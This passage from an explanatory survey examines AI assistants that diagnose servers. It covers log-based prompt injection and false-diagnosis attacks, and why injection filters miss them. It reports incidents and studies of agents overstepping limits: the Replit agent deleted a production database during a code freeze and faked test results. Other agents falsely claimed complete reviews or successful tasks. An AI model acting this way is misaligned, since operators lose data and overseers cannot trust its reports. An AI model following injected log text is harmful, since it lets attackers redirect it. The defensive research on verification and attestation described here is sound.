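These totals do not show that a model flagged an attack and ran a dangerous command in the same trial. For Sonnet, 115 and 31 add up to 146, which is fewer than the 160 trials, so the flagged trials and the dangerous ones might not overlap at all. The same is true of Opus.

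A case involving Gemini 2.5 Pro is more convincing. The model recognised a planted command as suspicious and removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address. It then ran the rest, which changed a setting in a production system. Shah calls this behaviour "sanitize and execute". The model treated the outside address as a flaw in an otherwise acceptable command, when it was a reason to distrust the source of the whole command.

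### Dangerous commands without an attacker

The harmless samples contained realistic errors and no planted text. Some were reports of resolved incidents that listed the original repair steps, included to test whether a model would repeat them. Llama 3.3 ran a dangerous command in 22 of 50 trials and Opus 4.6 in nine. This is a problem for a company that runs such an assistant even if no attacker plants text in its logs.

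Opus 4.6 ran a dangerous command in 15.6% of trials with planted text and in 18% of trials with harmless logs, so some of what looks like the effect of an attack may be the model's ordinary readiness to make changes. Sonnet 4.6 ran no dangerous commands on the harmless logs but did in 19.4% of the attack trials. Sonnet chose those commands itself rather than running the attacker's, but Shah attributes them to the influence of the planted text. Some may have been reasonable steps in an investigation that the scoring counted as dangerous.

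The scoring is one of LogJack's main limits. LogJack used text patterns to decide which commands were dangerous. Shah did not validate these patterns and describes them as brittle. Under the word-for-word rule, a model that ran a reworded version of the attacker's command would also not count as having run it. Shah wrote all the samples by hand, was the only person to judge their difficulty, and tested models in a purpose-built harness rather than a product companies use.

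The statistics are also less precise than they appear. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 2.3% for Sonnet, which assumes the 160 trials were independent. But each of 32 samples was run five times, and a model that resists a sample once will often resist it again. If the repeats added no information, the interval would extend to about 11%. The wide gap between Llama and the Claude models would remain under either calculation, but the order of the models in the middle of the table might change.

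### Filters that miss text inside logs

Cloud companies sell filters that scan a model's input for prompt injection. Shah tested four filters on the 32 attacks. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one, a "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" sample, and Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source filter from the company ProtectAI also caught one and raised a false alarm on a harmless log. Amazon's filter did not inspect the results of tool calls, so it could not catch any of the attacks. Shah works at Amazon but carried out the study independently. He reported Model Armor's failure to Google, which replied that its reward programme does not cover ways around its safety filters.

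Pasquini and colleagues found much the same with false diagnoses. Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (April 2025) flagged none of the planted text, and DataSentinel, a research system, flagged 15%. None of the three flagged any clean text, but this is expected of filters that flag so little.

The two studies explain these failures differently. Shah attributes them to the log format, because the filters flagged the same planted text when it arrived without its timestamps, error levels and service names. Pasquini and colleagues attribute them to the text's meaning, because a false diagnosis does not resemble the overriding orders that such filters look for. Both explanations could be right. Stripping the formatting before scanning might have helped the filters in Shah's test, but it would help less against a false diagnosis, which contains no order and would look just as ordinary without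 the formatting.

### LogInject: attacks on the summary

An attacker can also do harm through an assistant that only reads and summarises. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LogInject, a test for assistants that help security teams. It contains 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them with planted text. The attacks had four goals: hiding an attacker's activity, raising false alarms, leaking information and taking over the assistant's answer.

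The attacks succeeded in an average of 83.4% of cases across three models in commercial use, with a high of 88.2%. Karanjai and colleagues also split the planted text across several log entries, so that a filter checking one entry at a time would never process the whole text at once. The model received all the entries together and could still combine the pieces, and this version worked in 76.4% of cases. When input filtering, stricter instructions and output checks were combined, 8.4% of attacks still succeeded.

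Hiding activity and raising false alarms matter most for a diagnostic assistant, because neither requires the model to run a command. An assistant without the power to make changes could still report to an engineer that a compromised machine was healthy.

A smaller independent test produced much lower figures on a similar task. In Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, five open models summarised security logs in 2,250 runs, and the attack succeeded in 362 of them, or 16.1%. The rate rose to 60.4% when one poisoned log was among ten. The gap between 16% and 83% is a good reason not to quote any of these figures as a general success rate for log injection. Each was measured on a particular set of models, planted texts and tasks.

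### How current models score

Most of the models in these experiments were old by the autumn of 2026, and developers have since reported large improvements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, gives results for two tests of indirect prompt injection. In the first, an automated attacker called GPT-Red generated the attacks. Astra resisted 99.79% of them, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so attacks succeeded about one-eighteenth as often. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so some of the gain may come from training against the same attacker.

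The second test came from Gray Swan, an outside security company, and used 1,810 attacks on coding, tool-use and computer-use tasks. The chance that at least one attack succeeded within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that in Gray Swan's test, prompt injection succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of 5.5% within 15 attempts for the earlier Opus 4.8 (May 2026), and reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

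Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% within 15 attempts in Anthropic's figures and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the two companies' tests must have differed in some way.

Repeated attempts matter for logs because an outsider can easily send a website thousands of requests. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. In Anthropic's figures, single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which would give about 38% after 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 20.0%. The chance of success therefore seems to vary by scenario, with attacks failing every time in some and succeeding easily in others. An attacker who finds a weak scenario can succeed much more often than the average suggests.

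A model's score also depends heavily on the test. Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command in LogJack, but Tenet Security reported that its Ghostjacking text worked on the same model nine times out of ten. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attackers hijacked Sonnet 4.6 in 50.7% of attempts in Anthropic's browser tests without added safeguards. Even the ranking of models can change. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives failure rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for its sibling model Terra and 2.94% for Luna against GPT-Red's indirect attacks. Gray Swan's test reversed that order, with Sol the most robust of the three and Luna the least.

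### Orders, and what the scores leave out

OpenAI's card describes two tests that use planted instructions. In OpenAI's own indirect test, malicious instructions try to take an agent beyond what the user asked for. Gray Swan's test measures whether embedded instructions can redirect an agent towards harm, such as stealing or destroying data. Anthropic's Gray Swan score comes from the same kind of test. Some of the 1,810 attacks may present their instructions as error messages or repair advice, but the companies do not separate these from the rest in their headline figures.

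A false diagnosis would not fit either definition well. The assistant stays on the user's task of finding the cause of the errors and proposing a repair, and the planted text may contain nothing that reads as an instruction. A model that ignores every instruction in a log could still base its diagnosis on a false statement about which software was out of date.

The newest models may well be better at this too. GPT-4.1 resisted false diagnoses more often than GPT-4o, and a model that reasons more carefully about encryption and error codes is more likely to notice that the planted cause could not produce the symptom. But the gain from 96.23% to 99.79% against orders does not imply a similar improvement on AIOpsDoom's 90%, because the two figures measure different failures.

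A fair test of false diagnoses would need pairs of machines with the same log line attributing errors to outdated software, where the claim is true of only one machine. To pass on both, a model would have to check the installed version and find out whether it could cause the errors, because always believing or always distrusting such lines would produce a wrong diagnosis on one of the machines.

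## Misread output and false reports

A diagnostic assistant can be wrong about a machine even without an attack, just as some models in LogJack ran dangerous commands when given harmless logs. Sometimes a command returns output that is out of date, incomplete or from the wrong machine, and the assistant treats it as accurate. In other cases the output is correct, but the assistant reports that a failed repair worked or that it made a check it never ran.

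### Output that is wrong or incomplete

Some commands return a stored value without indicating its age. On Debian and Ubuntu, two common versions of Linux, the package manager lists available updates from a previously downloaded index. If the index is a month old, the list will omit an update that the web server's developers released last week. An assistant could then wrongly report that the web server is up to date, since neither the text nor the exit code shows that the index is old.

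Output can also be incomplete, because many harnesses cut long results to save context space. In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, a programmer described coding tools that cut a command's output until it was useless, and cases where the model did not detect that a command had failed. Diagnostic tools shorten individual values too. Volatility, which examines copies of a computer's memory, cuts Windows process names to 14 characters. For example, it lists "subject_srv.exe" as "subject_srv.ex", according to the documentation of *witness*, a small open-source tool that checks the findings of forensic assistants. An assistant that searches the list for the full name will find nothing and may conclude that the program was not running.

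Containers can mislead an assistant in two ways. On Linux, the process list inside a container normally includes only that container's programs, so it omits a program outside the container that is overloading the host. But the usual command for checking memory reports the memory of the whole host. If a web server runs in a container limited to 2 GB on a 64 GB host, the assistant may see 40 GB free and rule out a memory shortage, while the host keeps killing the server for exceeding its limit.

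An accurate reading can also come from the wrong machine. Large sites divide their visitors among several servers, so the assistant's test request may reach a healthy server while another is failing. Fortune (2026) describes a more damaging mix-up, in which an AI agent that was supposed to clean up duplicates erased the live system of its user, Grigorev. A small setup mistake on his new laptop had left the automation unable to distinguish the live system from the copies. Grigorev recovered his data with help from Amazon's cloud support, and wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" by letting it make and execute the changes from start to finish.

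Exit codes can make a success look like a failure, or the reverse. The search program grep returns 1 if it finds no match and a higher number if something goes wrong, so a harness that treats every nonzero code as a failure will report a failed search when the log just had no matches. The opposite error is common with restarts. Most Linux machines manage services with a program called systemd. For the simplest type of service, its restart command returns zero as soon as it has launched the program, even if the program crashes a second later.

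The assistant can catch most of these errors with a second check that would give a different result if the first reading were wrong. It can refresh the index before listing updates, read the container's own memory limit, or request a page a few seconds after the restart.

### Commands on a compromised machine

A second reading helps less if an intruder controls the machine. An intruder with administrator rights can replace the programs that list processes, files and network connections with versions that leave out his own. Security engineers call this kind of software a rootkit. Comparing a program's hash with a known good value can expose the swap, unless the intruder has also replaced the program that computes the hash. Investigators can avoid the replaced files by running clean copies from a trusted drive.

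Clean copies do not help if the intruder has altered the kernel, the core of the operating system, because every program gets its list of files and processes from it. An altered kernel can omit a process from every list and return a replaced file's original contents when a program reads the file to compute its hash. The output looks normal, the exit code is zero, and repeating the command gives the same false result.

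Investigators compare the machine's output with evidence that does not pass through its kernel. They can read the disk from another computer, or search a copy of the memory for traces of processes instead of using the system's own list. A network switch may have recorded traffic to an address that is missing from the machine's list of connections. Such differences are good grounds for suspicion, although short-lived programs also cause harmless ones. Attestation helps because its evidence comes from a protected component rather than from the machine's ordinary commands.

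### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025, an assistant lost a user's files after misjudging whether its own command had worked. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying Gemini CLI, Google's programming agent for the command line. He asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) gives the sequence, based on Gupta's analysis:

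1. Gemini correctly pointed out that it could not rename the folder it was working in. It proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.
2. It ran the command to create the folder. The command failed, but Gemini carried on as if it had succeeded.
3. It ran commands to move the files into the missing folder. If the destination does not exist, the Windows move command renames the file to the destination's name.
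4. Each file took the same new name and overwrote the one before it, so only the last file survived.

The account comes from Gupta, and AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* qualifies it with "reportedly" in the title. Gemini gave a different explanation, writing that the folder creation had "likely failed silently" and that the files had gone to an unknown location. A commenter in *Another AI fail*, a forum thread, found this implausible because moving files to a missing folder should produce an error. That is true of the Unix command mv when it moves several files at once, but Gupta's analysis concerns the Windows command. His explanation fits the loss better than Gemini's, though it is still a reconstruction.

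Gemini's apology also shows why an assistant's later explanation is poor evidence. The model was interpreting its earlier commands, and the word "likely" in the apology shows that it was guessing. Gupta said the missing safeguard was a read-after-write check, in which the program reads back what it has just written. In this case, listing the new folder before moving anything would have been enough.

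### The Replit database deletion

The same month, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with the agent of Replit, an online programming service. According to The Stack, he was using it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The agent deleted his live production database during a code freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything. Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says* puts the loss at 1,206 records about executives.

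In a post of 17 July, before the deletion, Lemkin accused the agent of covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports and of lying about a unit test, a small automatic check of one piece of code (TechTarget). After the deletion, the agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. Lemkin reported on 18 July that the rollback did work, in a post reproduced by LatestLY. Fortune (2025) reports that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Either way, the agent stated as fact a claim that trying the rollback would have disproved.

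Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called it "unacceptable". The evidence for the fake data and the misreported test is weaker because it comes from Lemkin's posts. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, and says "production" is a grand term for a quickly built pet project.

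Masad announced that Replit would separate development databases from production ones, improve rollback and add a mode for planning without making changes. These measures limit the damage an agent can do, but they would not stop it from reporting invented test results.

### How often recent models misreport their work

Newer models have since replaced those involved in both incidents. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested twelve newer models on five file-review tasks. These included a security audit and a check of the configuration files that define a company's cloud infrastructure. Each set of files fitted into every model's context window, so an agent could read them all.

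A program searched each agent's tool calls and results to find which files the agent had read. It counted a file as read if even one line unique to that file appeared there. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's report with this list. In 774 of 1,140 runs (68%), the agent had not read every file. It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in only 152. The table gives the number of runs for the eight proprietary models.

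| Model | Runs | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed to be complete | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100 | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 100 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
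| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 |

A model that resists prompt injection can still report its own work falsely. Opus 5 did very well against prompt injection, yet it claimed a full review in 36 of the 61 runs where it had skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

These percentages come from file review and do not carry over directly to diagnosis. But an assistant asked to check twelve servers could fail in a similar way, by checking eight and reporting that all twelve are healthy.

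In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied false claims of success in simulated customer service, where a database shows whether the agent issued the refund or changed the booking. The recorded conversations covered eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Agents failed in 1,730 of 9,876 conversations and claimed success in 616 (36%) of those failures, or about 6% of all conversations.

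False success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that this check kept false claims down. Telecom was the only domain with such a check, so something else about its tasks could also explain the difference.

### Checking each claim against a record

Asking a second model to judge from the transcript whether the assistant succeeded worked poorly when Advani tried it with five models and several kinds of instructions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, no combination scored above 0.65, even when the judge received the full specification of the task. The judges tended to accept confident closing phrases as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not trained on, which is good enough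 to select cases for human review. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better.

For facts that a command has returned, the harness does not need anyone's judgement, because an ordinary program can look them up. The check has five steps:

1. The harness runs the command and stores a record of the exact command, the host, the time, the exit code, the full output and the output's hash. It fills in the host from the connection it opened, and the model cannot edit the record.
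2. A parser extracts named fields from the output, such as a version number.
3. The model submits each factual claim in a fixed form that gives the host, the value, and the record and field where the value appears.
4. A program recomputes the hash to make sure that nobody has changed the stored output. It then compares the claimed host and value with the record.
5. The harness writes the report from the claims that passed, and marks or removes the others.

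Suppose the web server with the 404 errors is one of two, called web-1 and web-2, that run a program named nginx. The assistant has investigated web-2 and submits its findings. The harness has stored three records, shown here without their hashes and full output:

| Record | Command | Host | Time | Exit code | Field and value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Print the version of the nginx program on the disk | web-2 | 14:02:10 | 0 | installed_version: 1.28.0 |
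| R2 | Request the home page and read the server's version from the response | web-2 | 14:02:31 | 0 | running_version: 1.26.3 |
| R3 | Count the 404 errors in today's log | web-1 | 14:03:05 | 0 | count_404: 212 |

The assistant makes four claims:

| Claim | Record and field given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| web-2 has version 1.28.0 installed | R1, installed_version | Supported |
| web-2 is running version 1.28.0 | R2, running_version | Rejected, because the field contains 1.26.3 |
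| web-2 logged 212 errors today | R3, count_404 | Rejected, because the record is from web-1 |
| web-2's configuration passed its syntax test | None | Unsupported, because no record contains such a test |

If the assistant had cited R1 for the version that web-2 is running, the value would have matched. The program therefore also needs a rule about which field can support each kind of claim, and in this case only running_version can establish what is running.

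The engineer learns that somebody upgraded nginx on web-2 without restarting it, which the assistant's draft would have hidden. The log line and the signed inventory could therefore both be right. The cause of the 404s is still unknown, and nobody has counted the errors on web-2.

The tool *witness* applies this method to forensic findings. According to its documentation, the check has to compare values because an assistant can cite a command it really ran and still misstate the result. In one test, *witness* rejected a claim that gave a process number as 1233 when the record contained 1332. It also builds the report from the accepted claims and rereads every value from the stored records as it writes, so the model cannot introduce errors by rewording its findings.

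### What the comparison misses

An assistant can quote a record accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In another *witness* test, a claim correctly cited a network connection to 172.16.4.10 but described it as contact with an attacker's server outside the company. That address is in a range reserved for private networks, so the server could not have been outside. *witness* catches some such errors by listing, for each type of finding, the evidence that would refute it. If the tool that could supply this evidence has not run, *witness* marks the check "unavailable" and does not accept the finding. On one machine, it did not accept a claim that a process contained injected code, because nobody had run the scan for such code.

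Claims that something is absent need similar care. To report that "the log contains no errors," an AI needs a record showing that a search finished, covered the right file and period, and found none. Without that record, it has no evidence for the claim.

The comparison misses omissions because there is no claim to compare. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, a claim check could have caught the 409 false claims of a complete review but not the 213 reports that did not mention the gap. The harness can cover these cases by comparing the items requested with the items in its records. If the engineer asked about twelve servers and there are records from eight, the harness can add the names of the other four to the report.

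mcsinglewire's *Trusting the interpreter*, the documentation of a tool that lets a model look up the condition of a customer's devices, lists further errors of this sort. The model may stop after the first page of a long result, confuse two devices with similar names or drop a result that does not fit. The developers accept this because the tool can only read data, and they regard a wrong summary as a matter of software correctness and not of safety. That is too generous for diagnosis, where an engineer may leave a failing machine in service because the summary called it healthy.

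A strict comparison also rejects some true claims. For example, *witness* rejects the full name "subject_srv.exe" because the record contains only "subject_srv.ex", and the assistant has to resubmit the claim with the shorter name. A checker that rejected everything would never accept a false claim, so the developers also measure how often *witness* rejects true ones. Their test set has 519 claims that the evidence supports and 564 that it does not, all from two machines. Nobody outside the project appears to have repeated the test.

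*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) extends the method from single values to conclusions drawn from several. The model must write a formal proof that its answer follows from values a tool returned, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts or rejects the proof. The system can label an answer "verified" only if the proof passes, and otherwise it abstains. It also grades its evidence and never gives a conclusion a higher grade than its weakest premise.

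The system answered all 120 questions about tables correctly, compared with 114 for the same model using the same tools without proofs. People had prepared the formal version of each question in advance. When the models had to translate the questions themselves, Claude Sonnet mistranslated 3.3% of them and Claude Opus 1.7%. Shell output would probably be harder, because somebody first has to define what each field of each command means, and in Ren's system the proof has to assume that definition.

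### What a signed transcript proves

The comparison is only as reliable as the stored records. Anyone who can edit them after an incident can make a false report look supported or an accurate one look invented. Operators can protect the records by having the harness sign them.

Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) propose a common format for such transcripts in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*. They submitted the document in February to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. It is an early draft rather than a standard, and this version expired on 29 August 2026. The format has separate entries for the user's messages, the model's answers and reasoning, each tool call and each tool result. A digital signature covers the whole record. The first of the draft's seven goals is to assure readers that the record matches the conversation that took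 place.

If the signature is valid and the harness is trustworthy, an investigator can establish which commands the assistant requested and what output it received. The investigator could detect an invented test because the transcript would contain no call that ran it. Proving what the assistant saw requires the harness to record the text exactly as the model received it. If the harness shortens or filters the output first, it should store both the original and the altered version.

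A signature alone does not show that a log is complete, since somebody could leave out a whole session. Within a log, a hash chain makes most deletions visible. Each hash covers the latest entry and the previous hash: *h*<sub>*i*</sub> = H(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *e*<sub>*i*</sub>), where *e*<sub>*i*</sub> is entry *i*. Removing an entry from the middle therefore changes every later hash. If somebody removes the last entries, however, the shorter chain is still valid. The *witness* developers found this weakness in their own tool and fixed it by recording the chain's state in each report they issue, so that a later reader can tell if entries have disappeared. Birkholz and colleagues intend their records to work with transparency services, which keep signed statements in a log that outsiders can audit.

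If the harness keeps its signing key on the machine under investigation, an intruder with administrator rights can sign a forged transcript. An assistant whose shell can read the key could do the same. The harness should therefore sign transcripts on a separate machine that the assistant's commands cannot reach.

A transcript also does not show which output justified a conclusion. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the evidence that supports a conclusion from everything that influenced it. A tainted log line may have led the assistant to check the nginx version without supporting any statement about that version. The transcript records that the line came first, while the claim check records that R2 supports the finding. The paper surveys 71 works on tracing agents' actions and finds little reporting of traces protected against tampering, so operators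 have few tested systems to copy.

A signature also does not make the output true. Ren uses the phrase "wrong-but-attested" for the risk that remains when a system proves where a result came from but not that it is correct. If a rootkit hides a process, the harness will record and sign a process list without it, and a claim that the process is not running will pass the comparison. The signed transcript still shows afterwards that the assistant reported the list accurately and that the fault lay in the machine's output.

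## How system state is signed and checked

If a rootkit hides a process, the harness needs evidence from a source other than the machine's ordinary commands, and signed statements can supply some of it. These statements describe either desired state or measured state. Desired state is the configuration that an authorised person or process has declared for the system. Measured state is what a protected component of the system recorded as loaded or installed.

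For web-2, the desired state might be a signed file that lists nginx 1.28.0 among the approved packages. The signature proves that the company approved this version, but web-2 could have been switched off since the day of signing. The measured state might include the hash of the nginx 1.26.3 program file, which web-2's kernel recorded when nginx last started. This is good evidence of what started, but it does not show that anybody approved that version.

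The harness needs both the approved file and the kernel's entry to find a mismatch between them. An assistant that treated the approved file as a description of the machine would report that web-2 runs 1.28.0. If it treated the kernel's entry as a sign of approval, it could accept an intruder's program, because the kernel hashes malware like anything else.

The signed software inventory in the earlier example is weaker evidence than measured state. An ordinary program compiled the inventory by reading the disk, so an intruder with administrator rights could have falsified it before the company's software signed it.

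### Measured boot

A server's built-in firmware starts a boot loader, which starts the kernel. Code that runs at an early stage can tamper with everything that runs later, so a kernel's records are only as reliable as the kernel itself. In measured boot, each stage therefore hashes the next one before starting it and sends the hash to a protected chip.

The usual chip is a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM. A typical one has 24 registers for these hashes, according to UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry*, which lists what Linux software records in each. Osborn and Challener (2013) explain, for an older generation of the chip, that software cannot set these registers directly. It can only send a hash, which the chip folds into the current value:

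new = H(old || measurement)

The two bars mean that the chip joins the old value and the measurement end to end before hashing them.

Suppose, for example, that a machine has two measured components, a boot loader with hash *b* and a kernel with hash *k*. The register starts at zero. The firmware measures the boot loader, which changes the register to H(0 || *b*), and then starts the boot loader. The boot loader measures the kernel, which changes the register to H(H(0 || *b*) || *k*), and then starts the kernel.

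Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so the table replaces H with a toy rule that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. The approved boot loader's measurement is 23 and the approved kernel's is 58.

| Start-up sequence | Register after the first component | Register after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Approved boot loader (23), approved kernel (58) | 23 | 7 × 23 + 58 = 219, so 19 |
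| Altered boot loader (24), approved kernel (58) | 24 | 7 × 24 + 58 = 226, so 26 |
| Approved kernel (58), approved boot loader (23) | 58 | 7 × 58 + 23 = 429, so 29 |

The altered boot loader changes the final value even though the kernel is the same, because the second step starts from the result of the first. Reversing the order of the measurements changes it too, because the rule treats the old value and the new measurement differently. Both are also true of a real hash function.

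The toy rule has a weakness that SHA-256 does not. An attacker who altered the boot loader could follow it with a component that measures 51, which would return the register to 19, since 7 × 24 + 51 is 219. With SHA-256, the attacker would have to find a value *x* for which H(*r* || *x*) equals the approved result, where *r* is the register's value after the altered boot loader, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

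The altered boot loader could also send the approved kernel's hash to the chip and then start a different kernel. This would not hide the alteration, because the firmware sent the boot loader's own hash to the chip before starting it, and that hash affects the register's value until the machine restarts.

No earlier stage measures the firmware's first code, however, so the whole chain depends on that code being hard to replace. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe a similar chain in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 9334 in January 2023. They call such a starting point a root of trust. Somebody, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for it because the machine produces no evidence about it.

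A register's final value can show that something differed, but not what. The firmware and the operating system therefore keep a measurement log, which lists each component with its hash. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* reproduces one from an Ubuntu machine, with 136 entries that went into the registers. An intruder who controls the kernel can alter the log. To check it, a program recomputes each register's value, starting from zero and adding the logged hashes in order, and compares the results with the actual registers. If an intruder has removed or changed an entry, the values will not match.

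The program also needs the expected values. systemd includes a tool that uses the files that make up a kernel image to calculate the register value a machine should have after booting that image. The company can sign this value as a statement of desired state and compare it directly with the measured value. The company has to keep these values up to date because ordinary maintenance changes the registers. In the UAPI Group's list, a firmware update changes register 0, a boot loader update changes register 4, and repartitioning a disk changes register 5.

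An unexpected value does not prove that the boot went wrong. Arch Linux's *tpm2_pcrextend(1)* documents a command that extends a register with any hash the user types. An intruder with administrator rights could use it to make a good boot look bad, but not to hide a bad one.

### Remote attestation

If the assistant asked web-2 to print its registers, a rootkit could print the approved numbers. Remote attestation prevents this by having the chip sign the values with a private key that never leaves it. Suppose the company runs its verifier on a separate machine. The exchange has six steps:

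1. The verifier sends web-2 a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. web-2's chip signs the register values together with the nonce. web-2 returns the signed values and the measurement log.
3. The verifier checks the signature with the public key it holds for web-2's chip.
4. It checks that the signed nonce is the one it just sent.
5. It replays the log, compares the result with the signed registers, and looks up each logged hash in its list of expected values.
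6. It signs a verdict and sends it to the harness, which decides what the verdict allows.

In RFC 9334's terms, web-2 is the attester and the harness is the relying party. The endorser, usually the chip's maker, vouches that the chip protects its key. The expected hashes come from a reference value provider, such as the company that makes the software. By default, the relying party does not treat a machine as compliant until it receives a satisfactory verdict.

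The nonce prevents replay, because an old signed answer contains an old nonce. But it shows only when the chip signed the measurements, not when they were taken. If web-2 last started in March, the chip will sign the March measurements in October with a correct nonce. Birkholz and colleagues therefore call the time established by a nonce "rough". A signed timestamp on each measurement would be more precise, but it needs a trustworthy clock, which many protected environments lack. Alternatively, a central service can send out a new identifier at regular intervals. Every machine includes the latest one in its evidence, so the verifier does not have to track a separate nonce for each machine.

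A compromised web-2 could also forward the nonce to a healthy server and return that server's answer. The signature, nonce and measurements would all be correct, but they would belong to the wrong machine. The verifier detects this in the third step only if it requires the key of web-2's own chip. If it accepted any chip from a known manufacturer, the forwarded answer would pass.

RFC 9334 describes two ways for the verdict to reach the relying party. In the passport model, the verifier gives the signed verdict to the machine, which presents it to the relying party. In the background-check model, the relying party passes the machine's evidence to the verifier and receives the verdict directly. The background-check model suits diagnosis better because the suspect machine never handles the verdict. In the passport model, web-2 could present an old verdict, although it could not alter one.

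### Files loaded after start-up

The boot measurements stop at about the point where the kernel takes over, before nginx starts. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which is part of the kernel, continues the chain. Before a program runs, IMA hashes its file, writes the hash and the file's path to a log, and folds the entry into register 10. The administrator's policy determines what IMA covers, which might be every program and kernel module, or those plus every file that an administrator's account opens.

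Measuring a file does not stop it from running, but a separate IMA mode, appraisal, can block files that lack an approved hash or signature. A policy that covers only programs can miss scripts, because when someone runs a script with Python, the kernel runs Python and treats the script as a file that Python reads.

IMA also records only that a file was loaded, so its log may not show what is running now. On web-2, the log would contain the hash of nginx 1.26.3 from when the server started. When the assistant ran the newer program on the disk to print its version number, IMA would have measured that program too. The latest nginx entry would then be for 1.28.0, while 1.26.3 was still serving visitors. An assistant that took the latest entry as the running version would be wrong, even though the signed log was accurate.

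A signed hash tree protects files each time a program reads them. Linux's version for whole disk partitions, dm-verity, splits a read-only partition into blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each one. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so one block can hold 128 hashes. dm-verity then hashes these blocks of hashes, and repeats until one block remains. The company only has to sign the hash of that last block, called the root.

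A 4 GiB partition has 1,048,576 data blocks. Their hashes fill 8,192 blocks, the next level fills 64, and the top level fits in one. To check one data block against the root, the kernel computes four hashes, one for the data block and one for a block at each of the three levels above it. A partition larger than 8 GiB needs a fourth level and so a fifth hash. If any hash does not match, the read fails.

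The tree covers every file on the partition. It cannot cover data that changes in normal use, such as nginx's logs or a database, and it does not recheck a program once it is in memory. An old partition with a valid signature will pass unless something checks its version.

### Signed packages

Package signatures protect software on its way to the machine. Debian and Ubuntu sign a short file that contains the hashes of their package indexes, and each index contains the hashes of the packages it lists. The package manager checks the signature, then the index, then the package, so one signature can cover thousands of packages. Red Hat signs each package separately.

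Either method shows that the package came from the distribution and that nobody changed it on the way, but not what is on the disk a month later. If an intruder replaces the nginx program after installation, the original package still has a valid signature. Debian's package manager stores hashes of the installed files, which can reveal accidental damage. But the list of hashes is unsigned and on the same disk, so an intruder can change it too.

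A package signature also doesn't verify how the software is configured. A correctly signed copy of nginx will return 404s if its configuration points to an empty folder, so the desired state has to include hashes of approved configuration files.

### Sealed logs

Sealing protects a log against somebody who breaks in later. The machine divides time into intervals and seals each interval's entries with a secret key. It then derives the next key and destroys the old one. In the simplest scheme, *k*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = H(*k*<sub>*i*</sub>), where H is a one-way hash function. An intruder who breaks in during the ninth interval finds *k*<sub>9</sub> and can calculate all later keys and forge new entries. He cannot reverse the hash to find *k*<sub>8</sub>, so he cannot rewrite entries from earlier intervals without detection. The operator keeps the starting key on another machine and uses it to check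 every seal.

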